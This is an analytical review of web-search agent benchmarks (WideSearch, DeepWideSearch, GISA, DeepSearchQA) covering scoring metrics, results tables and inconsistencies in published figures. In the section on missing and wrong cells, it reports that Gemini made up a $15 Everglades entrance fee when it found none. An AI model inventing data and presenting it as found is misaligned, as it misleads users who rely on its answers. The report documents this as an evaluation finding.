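As single agents, Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than o3 on item F1, 57.9% to 52.6%, but o3 had the higher success rate, with 4.5% of its tables perfect compared with 2.3% of Claude's. Claude also led on item F1 and o3 on success rate in the other two set-ups.

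This can happen because item F1 doesn't depend on where the errors are. As single agents, o3 had a row F1 that was 65% of its item F1, and Claude had one that was 55%, so o3's errors seem to have been concentrated in fewer rows than Claude's.

However, the success rates are based on few perfect tables. In 800 runs each, o3 produced 36 and Claude 18, from only 18 and 10 different tasks, so chance could account for the difference. The three set-ups were also tested on the same 200 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate benchmarks would be.

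Which score matters more depends on how the table will be used. If someone will check every entry, Claude's higher item F1 saves them more work. If a program will use the table unchecked, only a perfect table is safe, and neither agent produces enough of those.

### Average runs and best runs

The results above are Avg@4 scores, the means of four runs. WideSearch also reports the best of the four runs, as Max@4 for F1 and Pass@4 for perfect tables. Across all the systems, Max@4 was 8 to 16 points higher than Avg@4 on item F1, and using it can change the ranking. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, with its thinking mode on, scored 48.3% on Avg@4, behind o3's 52.6%, but 63.9% on Max@4, ahead of o3's 62.3%. Doubao's scores varied more from run to run, which raises Max@4. A user who doesn't have the reference answer can't tell which of four tables is the best, so Avg@4 is closer to what the user would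 get.

Pass@4, the share of tasks with at least one perfect table in four runs, helps show whether an agent keeps succeeding on the same tasks. The multi-agent version of o3 produced 41 perfect tables in 800 runs. If every task had been equally likely to succeed, Pass@4 would have been about 19%. It was actually 9.5%, or 19 tasks, so the successes came from a small group of tasks that o3 completed about half the time.

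Wong and colleagues also ran Kimi K2 up to 128 times per task. Its Max@128 on item F1 was close to 80%, while its Pass@128 was below 20%. They conclude that finding individual facts isn't particularly difficult, but getting a whole table right is. The gap between the two scores supports this, although even the best of 128 tables was about 20 points short of a perfect item F1. Max@N scores the single best table and doesn't combine correct parts of several, so the runs together may have found more of the facts than the 80% score suggests.

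The leaderboard on the *WideSearch* website mixes two sets of tasks. For most of the models, its Avg@4 figures cover all 200 tasks, but its Pass@4 and Max@4 figures match the paper's results for the 100 English tasks alone. All of o3's figures cover the full 200. The leaderboard therefore exaggerates Claude Sonnet 4's lead over o3 in Max@4 item F1, which it shows as 70.3% to 62.3%. Claude scored 66.7% on all 200 tasks, so about half of that lead comes from the easier English tasks.

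### Why perfect tables are rare

If an agent gets each cell right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect table with n cells is

chance of a perfect table = pⁿ

For an even chance, p must be 0.5^(1/n). The average English table has 939 cells, which requires an accuracy of about 99.93% per cell.

| Table | Cells | Error rate for an even chance of a perfect table | Chance of a perfect table at 99.9% per cell |
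| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small table | 100 | 1 in 145 | 90% |
| Average English task | 939 | 1 in 1,355 | 39% |
| Average Chinese task | 2,001 | 1 in 2,887 | 14% |
| Concert list | 2,665 | 1 in 3,845 | 7% |

An agent that gets 99% of cells right would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of filling in a table of average length (939 cells) without an error.

Real errors tend to come in groups, though, which leaves more tables without errors than the same number of scattered errors would. If errors were independent, the people in the human test, with an item F1 of 82.4%, would never have produced a perfect table of that length, let alone four out of 20. An agent that misses a tour loses all of its concerts at once, and an agent that finds a complete and reliable list can copy hundreds of correct cells from it.

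Most tables are also smaller than average. Of the 100 English tasks, 79 have fewer than 1,000 cells, and three with more than 5,000 raise the mean. An agent's success rate therefore depends heavily on the smaller tables, and adding or removing a few of them would change its success rate more than its item F1.

### What a judge model can certify

Wong and colleagues compared their scoring program with human experts on 200 answers from commercial systems, one for each task. The experts marked individual cells, and the program's marks matched theirs 98.3% of the time with o4-mini as the judge model, 98.0% with GPT-4.1 and 97.8% with Doubao.

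This is good enough for item F1. If 2% of cell verdicts are wrong, all in the same direction, the score moves by only about 2 points.

Judge errors affect the success rate far more than F1, as they do on long lists. In a table of 939 cells, a 2% error rate means about 19 wrong verdicts. If errors were independent, a judge that wrongly rejected 2% of correct cells would almost never accept a perfect table of this size. To accept such a table half the time, it could wrongly reject no more than 1 correct cell in 1,355.

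The scoring program marked some tables as perfect, so its errors must be unevenly spread, or those tables must be fairly small. Many of the columns are scored by rules, which involve no judgement. The judge's verdicts may also differ from people's mostly on doubtful cells, which a perfect table might not contain. But the overall agreement rate of 98% doesn't separate correct cells marked wrong from wrong cells marked correct, so it can't show how many of the tables marked perfect really are, or how many perfect tables failed.

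The agreement rate may also be somewhat too high, because the team had already revised the tasks until the program and the experts agreed on a commercial system's answers. People could check the success rate more usefully by reviewing every table that the program marked perfect, along with those that failed by only one or two cells. For the best system of 2025, the program marked only 41 tables perfect.

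### Missing cells and wrong cells

The next table splits the single agents' results by language, in per cent.

| Model | Language | Item precision | Item recall | Item F1 | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | English | 69.8 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Chinese | 65.1 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | English | 68.3 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 7.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | Chinese | 57.3 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 2.0 |
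| Gemini 2.5 Pro | English | 65.6 | 53.7 | 56.4 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chinese | 60.5 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2 | English | 67.1 | 57.6 | 59.9 | 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Chinese | 63.2 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | English | 60.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chinese | 54.3 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 0.3 |

(The F1 scores are means over tasks, so they are lower than the F1 of the mean precision and recall next to them.)

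Recall was lower than precision for every system, and Wong and colleagues call it the main bottleneck. Their examples of missed cells all come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked for the GDP growth of every country in sub-Saharan Africa, the agent made one search, found figures for the region as a whole and gave up. On a task about leading universities, it searched for the rankings but never for the application deadlines and fees.

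About a third of the cells that the agents submitted also failed to match the reference. In one case, Gemini took an admission requirement from the University of Houston's website and entered it under Harvard. In another, it found no entrance fee for Everglades National Park in June 2025 and made up a $15 fee.

Splitting the work among sub-agents mostly helped by filling in missing cells. Across all 200 tasks, it raised Claude's recall by 5.2 points and its precision by 1.2 points.

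### The Chinese tasks are longer

All the single agents scored 8 to 15 points lower on item F1 in Chinese than in English. The Chinese tables are more than twice as large on average, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. Twenty-four of the Chinese tables have over 2,000 cells, compared with eight of the English ones.

Two patterns suggest that length matters. Recall fell more than precision, as one would expect if agents stop before they reach the end of a long list. Also, the models from Chinese companies (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-R1 and the two versions of Doubao) lost an average of 11.8 points on the Chinese tasks, while Claude, o3 and Gemini lost 11.3. If the language were the main problem, the Chinese companies' models would probably have lost less.

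Neither pattern rules out an effect of language. The agents searched with Bing, which may cover Chinese websites less well, and the questions differ between English and Chinese. A fairer test would use the same questions in both, or at least compare tables of similar size. The commercial version of o3 is an exception to the general drop, with an item F1 of 45.0% in English and 46.0% in Chinese.

The results by topic are even harder to interpret, because splitting the tasks into 18 topics and two languages leaves only five or six in an average group. If row F1 varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error for a group that size is about 25 points. Wong and colleagues report that tasks on academics and transportation were difficult for all the models, and that the multi-agent set-up helped on nearly every topic, but they suggest using the breakdown only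 to look for general patterns.

### Scores in 2026

Item F1 has risen to around 80%, but the newer results use different summaries and harnesses.

| System | Model | Summary | Item F1 (%) | Row F1 (%) | Success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideSeek-R1 | Own model with 4 billion parameters | Avg@4 | 40.0 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| Web$hell | GPT-5.6 Luna | Not stated | 78.2 | not reported | not reported |
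| Web2BigTable | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash | Avg@4 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 38.5 |
| SearchOS | GLM-5 | Max@3 | 80.3 | 56.5 | not reported |
| OpenRouter's test | GPT-5.6 Sol, high | Not stated | 84.0 | not reported | not reported |

The top score is an item F1 of 84.0%, which GPT-5.6 Sol reached with Perplexity's search and a limit of 25 turns. It comes from an August 2026 test by OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The test compared four models using four search providers and limits of 1, 5 or 25 turns (OpenRouter, 2026). The top score is slightly above the 82.4% for one person, although the human figure comes from only 20 tasks.

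Developers also quote WideSearch scores when they release a model. LLM Stats' *WideSearch* page lists Kimi K2.6 at 80.8%, Kimi K2.5 at 79.0% and Qwen3.6 Plus at 74.3%, without naming the measure or the harness. These scores are presumably item F1, since a success rate of 80% would be more than twice the best success rate in the table.

SearchOS's and Web2BigTable's similar item F1 scores are not directly comparable, because Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SearchOS-V1*, ran each task three times and kept the best result. In the 2025 tests, Max@4 was 8 to 16 points higher than Avg@4, so SearchOS's average could be well below 80%. Their own comparison is more informative because they scored every method by its best of three runs. A simple single agent had an item F1 of 72.9%, so the SearchOS harness added about 7 points, mostly through higher recall. The harness keeps a shared record of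 which cells are still empty and sends up to eight sub-agents to fill them.

Kim and colleagues also compared their four ways of accessing the web on WideSearch. GPT-5.6 Luna's item F1 ranged from 66.0% with a command-line browser to 78.2% with their own Web$hell interface. This 12-point range is wider than the gap between most of the models in the 2025 results. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged the results for all four interfaces, so any leniency towards its own wording probably affected them in similar ways.

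Item F1 alone can mislead, as the smallest model's results show. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WIDESEEK-R1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to act as both the main agent and up to ten parallel sub-agents. They describe its performance as comparable to that of DeepSeek-R1, a single agent with 671 billion parameters. Their item F1 scores are close (40.0% for WideSeek-R1 and 41.3% for DeepSeek-R1), and both have a success rate of 0.4%. But WideSeek-R1's row F1 is 15.3%, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 20.7%, so it completes noticeably fewer rows.

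### One very high success rate

In *Web2BigTable*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report perfect tables in 38.5% of runs, more than seven times the best rate from 2025. GPT-5 mini plans the work and divides it into parts of 10 to 20 items. Up to ten copies of Gemini 3 Flash then carry it out, sharing their findings in a common file. As single agents, the two models had success rates of 4.0% and 3.0%.

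Most of the gain depends on training. The planner learned to divide tasks by practicing on 20 questions with known answers, which the team made by changing details of WideSearch tasks, such as the time range. Without this training, the success rate fell to 7.0% and item F1 to 62.9%. The planner learned general strategies that could well help on other tasks, such as dividing a concert list by tour instead of by year. But the practice questions closely resemble some test questions. Separate scores for the test tasks that the team didn't adapt would show whether this inflated the result.

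Some figures in the paper's example are inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini alone returned 81 rows for a concert list that they count as 534 rows, and that its item F1 was 71.3%. Even if all 81 rows were perfect, F1 would be 2 × 81/(81 + 534), or 26%. The example may use a different calculation from the main results, but the discrepancy is a reason to check the scoring before relying on the 38.5%.

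SearchOS reran Web2BigTable and reported an item F1 of 73.8% and a row F1 of 54.5%. Both are lower than Web2BigTable's original averages of 80.1% and 63.5%, even though the rerun counted the best of three attempts. SearchOS seems to have used GLM-5 for all the methods, so the different model could explain some of the drop.

### Scores that look comparable

*FALCA* (2026), a method for training search agents, reports item F1 on the 100 English tasks only. Its figures aren't comparable with scores on all 200 tasks, because single agents in 2025 scored 8 to 15 points higher in English than in Chinese.

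*Ko-WideSearch* (2026) applies the same idea to 228 tables from Korean sources. Its "Item-F1" measures whether an agent found the right set of entries, not whether it filled in the cells correctly, and GPT-5.5 scores 92.8% on it. "Column-F1" measures the cells, and Claude Opus 4.7 has the best result at 75.6%. GPT-5.5 found nearly all the entries but got every detail right for only about half of them, with a row F1 of 53.7%, and it completed 19.3% of the tables.

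## DeepWideSearch and GISA: scoring by column and by answer format

To fill in a table like those in WideSearch, an agent has to find the right entities, one for each row, and then look up their details. Item F1, the F1 score over cells, combines both abilities in one number. Suppose a reference table lists the name, height, year of construction and owner of 12 lighthouses (48 cells), and two agents each submit a table with no lighthouses that don't belong in it.

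| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lighthouses found | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Correct details for those lighthouses | 12 of 36 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct cells, including names | 24 of 48 submitted | 16 of 16 submitted |
| Item F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 on the name column | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Agent A returns the whole list but gets most of the details wrong, while Agent B returns only a third of the list but makes no errors. A developer would have to fix different things in each agent, and item F1 doesn't show this.

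The last row of the table is column F1, which counts only the key column, here the name. (The "Column-F1" in Ko-WideSearch is a different measure.) Because a row counts only if its key matches, the two scores for a single table are related:

item F1 = column F1 × share of cells in the matched rows that are correct

This is 1.00 × 24/48 for Agent A and 0.50 × 16/16 for Agent B. Dividing a benchmark's average item F1 by its average column F1 gives an average of that share, weighted by each task's column F1.

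### How DeepWideSearch combines riddles and tables

Column F1 comes from *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Alibaba released in October 2025. Its 220 tasks are in English and Chinese, and each starts with a riddle. The agent has to solve the riddle to learn what the table is about, called the core entity.

The team made 85 of the tasks by widening deep questions, which ask for a single fact that is hard to find. It took 100 such questions from the BrowseComp benchmark and its Chinese counterpart and dropped those with unsuitable answers, such as dates. Annotators then designed and filled in a table about each remaining answer. One question describes the Chinese badminton player Lin Dan without naming him. The agent has to identify him and then list his competition results from 2010 to 2020.

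The other 135 tasks are WideSearch questions with a riddle in place of a name. A search agent collected information about the named entity and wrote the riddle, Claude Sonnet 4 merged it into the question, and human annotators checked the result. A question about iPhones, for example, now describes Apple as a company based in a Silicon Valley city named after an Italian saint.

In DeepWideSearch, the difficult identification usually comes first, and an agent that gets it wrong will probably get the whole table wrong. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks often work in the opposite order. For example, someone looking for fast-growing pet shops on Asian shopping sites would first collect many candidates and then investigate each one.

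### Finding rows and filling them in

The table shows average scores over four runs, in per cent. Core-entity accuracy is the share of tasks in which the agent identified the core entity. The last column is item F1 divided by column F1. WebSailor, OWL, Flash-Searcher and A-MapReduce are agent frameworks, and Chen and colleagues ran the last two.

| Model | Framework | Core-entity accuracy | Column F1 | Item F1 | Row F1 | Success rate | Correct cells in matched rows |
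| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | No web access | 58.4 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 9.6 | 0.3 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | WebSailor | 74.3 | 37.2 | 26.0 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No web access | 58.0 | 32.6 | 19.9 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | WebSailor | 70.9 | 42.0 | 32.9 | 16.9 | 2.4 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No web access | 74.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 | 15.4 | 0.9 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OWL | 66.1 | 34.8 | 28.8 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 83 |
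| GPT-5 mini | Flash-Searcher | 75.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 19.4 | 2.6 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini | A-MapReduce | 79.1 | 51.8 | 42.1 | 26.4 | 4.4 | 81 |

Gemini's item F1 was lower with web access than without it because it missed more rows. In the rows it did find, the share of correct cells rose from 71% to 83%. Lan and colleagues report that Gemini's agents produced invalid tables, made faulty tool calls or left tasks unfinished in 24% of cases on average. A failed run finds no rows, so it lowers column F1 but doesn't affect the share of correct cells in the rows found.

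Similarly, A-MapReduce outscored Flash-Searcher because it found more of the rows. Both used GPT-5 mini and were about equally accurate within the rows they found.

*WebSwarm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher item F1 of 58.4% and a success rate of 6.6%, but only for the English tasks. Its success rates are consistent with a set of 76 tasks, in which case 6.6% means five perfect tables. The English tasks probably include fewer of the widened questions, which are harder, because at most 20 of those questions came from the English BrowseComp.

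### The two halves of DeepWideSearch

These percentages are averages for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without web access, and for the eight agents that Lan and colleagues built from them.

| Origin of the tasks | System | Core-entity accuracy | Column F1 | Item F1 | Row F1 | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideSearch (135) | No web access | 90.1 | 50.9 | 38.0 | 17.2 | 1.2 |
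| WideSearch (135) | Agents | 88.4 | 44.1 | 33.5 | 15.6 | 1.2 |
| BrowseComp (85) | No web access | 31.8 | 13.7 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| BrowseComp (85) | Agents | 33.9 | 13.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

The riddles added to WideSearch questions were meant to require a web search, but the models solved 90% of them from memory, so these tasks mostly test wide search. On the BrowseComp tasks, the agents missed the core entity two-thirds of the time.

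Most of the gap in column F1 between the halves comes from unsolved riddles. If a wrong core entity always means a column F1 of zero, the agents averaged about 41% on the BrowseComp tasks whose riddle they solved, compared with 50% on the WideSearch tasks. Column F1 separates finding rows from filling them in, but on this benchmark a low score can mean that the agent failed to solve the riddle or that it failed to list the rows. Core-entity accuracy is needed to tell which.

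The published averages for the whole benchmark make web access look worse than it was. The average core-entity accuracy is listed as 58.1% for the agents and 67.6% for the models without web access. But the averages for the benchmark's two halves imply 67.3% for the agents, as do the agents' individual results.

At least one riddle appears to be faulty. It asks about a Soviet physicist who won a major prize in 2023 and wants a table of the other scientists who received awards that year, but the reference answer lists the Nobel laureates of 2003, including the physicist, Alexei Abrikosov. GPT-5 in WebSailor searched the 2023 prizes, found nobody who fitted and returned an empty table. Lan and colleagues present this as an agent failing to reconsider its approach, but the agent's conclusion was reasonable given the year in the question.

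### Item precision for correct entities only

Another Alibaba team with many of the same members, Lan, Henry and colleagues (2026), studied its own agent in *Table-as-Search*. The agent records its progress in a database table, where the empty cells show what it still has to look up. The team added column F1 to WideSearch to measure how well the agent finds entities separately from how well it extracts their details. The last column below is again item F1 divided by column F1, and all scores are in per cent.

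| Model | Set-up | Column F1 | Item F1 | Correct cells in matched rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single agent | 61.3 | 48.6 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Multi-agent | 68.0 | 56.6 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Table-as-Search | 74.7 | 60.5 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single agent | 62.1 | 49.9 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Multi-agent | 55.4 | 45.7 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Table-as-Search | 66.8 | 52.7 | 79 |

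The share of correct cells hardly changes, so nearly all the differences in item F1 come from how many rows each set-up found. Keeping a table helped the agents find more entities but did not make them more accurate about the ones they found.

The team also wrote 20 business queries, such as finding 30 merchants that sell Adidas trainers in Spain at competitive prices, with each merchant's phone number, email address and chief executive. Nobody has a complete list of such merchants, so four experts judged the answers. For these queries, the researchers report column F1 and a special version of item precision:

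item precision = correct details for correctly identified entities / all details for those entities

The score leaves out details about a merchant that doesn't meet the criteria, since column F1 already penalises that mistake. In the lighthouse example, Agent A would score 12/36, or 33%, and Agent B 100%. For WideSearch, the same paper uses "item precision" in its ordinary sense, calculated over all submitted cells.

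| System | Column F1 (%) | Item precision (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, single agent | 39.5 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, multi-agent | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 51.2 | 58.3 |
| Table-as-Search | 55.9 | 63.5 |
| Table-as-Search with a smaller search model | 52.7 | 67.7 |

Here the two abilities did not improve together. Adding sub-agents to Claude left its column F1 unchanged but raised its item precision by 9 points. Using a smaller model trained for search to do the searching lowered column F1 by 3 points and raised item precision by 4. With 20 queries, the 3-point and 4-point differences could be chance.

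Comparing systems by item precision can also be unfair, because each system is scored on the entities it found. An agent that finds only large, well-known merchants can look up their phone numbers more easily than one that also finds obscure merchants. A fairer comparison would use only the merchants that both agents found.

### GISA's four answer formats

*GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates results by the form of the answer. Annotators browsed websites on ten topics, noted questions that occurred to them and turned these into 373 queries. The answer to one query is a table of South Korea's presidents and whether each declared martial law. The team removed every query that DeepSeek-V3.2 could answer perfectly from memory.

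| Format | Queries | Average number of items | Scores besides exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item | 22 | 1.0 | None |
| Set (order doesn't matter) | 50 | 16.9 | F1 on entries |
| List (order matters) | 48 | 13.7 | F1 on entries, order score |
| Table | 253 | 46.0 | Item F1, row F1 |

Exact match applies to every format. The order score for lists is

order score = 2M / T

where T is the total number of entries in the two lists and M is the number that match in order. To find M, the program looks for the longest run of consecutive entries that both lists contain, then does the same with the parts before and after it.

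If the reference is A, B, C, D, E and an agent submits B, C, D, E, A, the longest shared run has four entries and nothing else matches, so the order score is 8/10, or 0.80. Submitting the list backwards gives 2/10, or 0.20. Both submissions score 1 on F1, which ignores order, and 0 on exact match.

Agents rarely got the order wrong. For all 16 systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, average order scores were only 0.5 to 2.8 points below F1, so the main difficulty with lists was finding the right entries.

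A program computes all these scores without a judge model. It first removes differences in details such as capital letters, spaces and currency symbols. The same answer always gets the same score, but the rules don't cover synonyms, so a correct answer worded differently can fail. Answers can also fail because of their format. In 50 failed answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 31.7% of the errors were failures to follow instructions, such as wrong column headings.

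### Results by format

The table gives exact match for each format and then the F1 scores, in per cent. The models in the first six rows used the same search tool and page reader, with at most 30 tool calls. The last row gives results for a commercial product.

| Model | Item | Set | List | Table | All queries | Set F1 | List F1 | Table item F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
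| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6 | 28.0 | 22.9 | 13.0 | 19.3 | 64.9 | 59.2 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 10.7 | 18.0 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.2 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 7.9 | 15.6 | 61.7 | 50.5 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 50.0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 8.7 | 15.3 | 62.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.6 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 6.3 | 14.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 4.3 | 9.7 | 52.4 | 36.5 | 43.9 |
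| o4-mini Deep Research | 18.2 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 63.0 | 53.7 | 56.5 |

Claude, Kimi and Gemini each have the highest exact-match score in this group on a different format. The commercial system comes close to the best set F1 but answered only 4 of the 22 item queries correctly. Zhu and colleagues report that it made many formatting errors.

The benchmark also separates 223 stable queries, whose answers should stay correct for at least three years, from 150 live ones, whose answers the team planned to update monthly. Kimi K2.5 got 18.4% of the stable queries and 11.3% of the live ones exactly right. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Kimi, the newest model they tested, had seen some stable answers in training. That is possible, but the 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points.

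### Why the formats don't average

Claude's 63.6% on items is a success rate, with 14 of 22 answers right. Its 64.9% on sets is a mean F1 over 50 sets, only 14 of which were completely right. The average of the two scores is therefore neither a success rate nor an F1.

Song and colleagues nevertheless combine exact match on items with F1 on the other formats in their overall GISA score. For Qwen3-235B, they list the same four scores as Zhu and colleagues but give an overall result of 45.6%, while Zhu and colleagues give 9.7%. Weighting the four scores by the number of queries gives 43.9%. Someone comparing the two published overall figures might conclude that the model had improved almost fivefold.

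Zhu and colleagues use exact match for every format, so the score at least means the same thing throughout. The average still depends on the mix of formats, because 68% of the queries ask for tables, and long answers are harder to get entirely right. Gemini 3 Pro beats DeepSeek-V3.2 over all queries, 15.3% to 14.5%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 would win 29.7% to 26.9% if each format had equal weight. Reporting the four formats separately avoids choosing weights.

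### A few queries behind a large percentage

With 22 item queries, each correct answer adds 4.5 points, and a score of 50% has a margin of error of 21 points. Song and colleagues report that their WebSwarm agent raised exact match on items from 27.3% to 40.9%, or from six correct answers to nine.

Zhang and colleagues report even coarser figures in their tests of SearchOS, where they kept the best of three runs. The six methods scored 0%, 16.7%, 16.7%, 33.3%, 50.0% and 50.0% on items. No whole number of correct answers out of 22 gives 16.7% or 33.3%. These scores require 6, 12 or 18 queries, but the paper says GISA has 373 queries and mentions no subset.

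If there were six item queries, the methods answered between zero and three correctly, and a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. The selection may also have been unusual, since the simple single agent in that test scored 0% with GLM-5, whereas GLM-4.7, an earlier model in the same series, had correctly answered half of the 22 item queries in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

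## DeepSearchQA: F1 on complete lists of answers

GISA's overall score depends on its mix of four answer formats. DeepSearchQA instead treats every answer as a list, even if it has only one entry. Google DeepMind released the benchmark in December 2025 and described it in a paper the following month. It has 900 prompts in 17 fields, such as health, finance, sports and travel. F1 measures whether the agent found the right entries and left out the wrong ones, since the lists have no columns to fill in.

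### Chains of filters

About 65% of the prompts have a set of several items as the answer, and the other 35% have a single answer. A set can contain everything that meets certain conditions, or the answers to several sub-questions. The agent has to work out from the wording whether to give a single answer or a set. Harbor, a framework for running agent tests, keeps the reference answer and the answer type out of the agent's instructions.

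One prompt comes from someone who wants to move to another city in the UK. It asks the agent to narrow down a list in four steps:

1. From the 65 cities in Hometrack's 2023 price index, keep those with an average house price below £200,000.
2. Of these, keep the five English cities with the highest percentage of green space, according to Ordnance Survey.
3. Of these, keep the three with the highest percentage of people in work in 2022, according to the Office for National Statistics.
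4. Remove any city that introduced a clean air zone before January 2024.

The answer has at most three cities. If the agent wrongly drops a city in step 1, that city can't come back, and another may take its place in step 2. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would get all four steps right 66% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Some mistakes don't affect the final answer, though. An agent that picks the wrong fifth city in step 2 still gets full marks if step 3 would have removed both that city and the correct one.

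Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of complexity:

- Structured retrieval means finding obscure facts in the right order. For example, an agent must work out in which state LaMotte established a fort before it can list the cities there with Amtrak stations.
- Context management means keeping track of large amounts of material, such as 50 legal case files in which the agent must find every mention of one section.
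- Logical reasoning means calculating or inferring something that no page states, such as which US state has the most Fortune 500 headquarters relative to its population, leaving out states without a corporate income tax.

A prompt can involve more than one kind. The house-moving prompt requires the agent to do structured retrieval from four sources and keep track of the shrinking list.

To check the reference answers, three reviewers researched the prompts without seeing them. Where a reviewer's answer differed from the reference answer, the team corrected the reference answer, rejected the reviewer's answer or dropped the prompt as ambiguous. The prompts also refer to a fixed date or source, so that the answers should not change. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers disagreed with the original answers, which would have given some idea of how many errors remain.

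### Four categories of answer

The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the prompt, the reference answer and the agent's response. It marks each expected item as found or not found, then lists any "excessive answers" that are not in the reference. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSearchQA Evaluation for AI-Q Deep Researcher*, a guide to running the benchmark, the precision formula counts both the items found and the excessive answers as the agent's submitted list.

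Each answer also falls into one of four categories. The table uses an example from the judge's instructions, where the reference answer is Belgium and France.

| Category | What the agent submitted | Example | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully correct | Every reference item and nothing else | Belgium, France | 1.00 |
| Correct with extraneous answers | Every reference item and at least one other | Belgium, France, Italy | 0.80 |
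| Partially correct | Some of the reference items, with or without others | Belgium | 0.67 |
| Fully incorrect | None of the reference items | Italy | 0 |

The share of fully correct answers is the success rate. The main score is F1, as a macro average over the prompts.

The number of items in a reference answer isn't fixed, because the data set stores each answer as text and the judge decides how to divide it up. One answer gives the years 2009 and 2020 for Hungary, Bulgaria, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and 2020 alone for North Macedonia. That could be four items (one per country) or seven (one per country and year). If an agent leaves out 2020 for Hungary, its F1 with seven items is 2 × 6/(6 + 7), or 0.92. With four, it is 2 × 3/(3 + 4), or 0.86, and lower still if the judge also lists the incomplete Hungarian entry as excessive. The success rate is the same with four items or seven, because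 the answer isn't fully correct either way.

Gupta and colleagues intend the benchmark to test whether agents recognise when two names refer to the same thing and remove the duplicate. The judge's instructions also weaken this test, because the judge counts an answer as excessive only if it isn't in the reference. An agent that lists one country under two names may therefore not be penalised.

### The first results

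Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, ran the tests. The table gives percentages, with 95% margins where Gupta and colleagues published them. The partially correct share is 100% minus the other three categories.

| Agent or model | Fully correct | Correct with extras | Partially correct | Fully incorrect | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 ± 3.2 | 10.3 ± 2.0 | 13.7 | 10.0 ± 2.0 | 81.9 |
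| GPT-5 Pro, high | 65.2 ± 3.1 | 8.1 ± 1.8 | 12.6 | 14.1 ± 2.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5, high | 59.4 ± 3.2 | 6.6 ± 1.6 | 14.1 | 19.9 ± 2.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 ± 3.2 | 9.9 ± 2.0 | 20.8 | 12.8 ± 2.2 | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 ± 3.3 | 11.7 ± 2.1 | 23.9 | 20.1 ± 2.6 | 66.5 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 40.4 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 1.8 | 27.7 | 24.2 ± 2.8 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9 ± 2.9 | 5.9 ± 1.5 | 22.9 | 45.3 ± 3.3 | 43.0 |
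| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.0 ± 2.9 | 4.2 ± 1.4 | 21.2 | 50.7 ± 3.4 | 40.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 16.0 ± 2.4 | 2.9 ± 1.1 | 16.8 | 64.3 ± 3.1 | 27.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8 ± 2.2 | 1.9 ± 0.9 | 14.3 | 71.0 ± 3.0 | 22.2 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that deep research agents outperform reasoning models used on their own. Their table doesn't support this as a general rule, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both beat o3 Deep Research and o4-mini Deep Research. The best evidence for their conclusion comes from comparing Google's agent with Gemini 3 Pro, which *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) describes as the model at the agent's core. The agent's share of fully correct answers was 9.5 percentage points higher.

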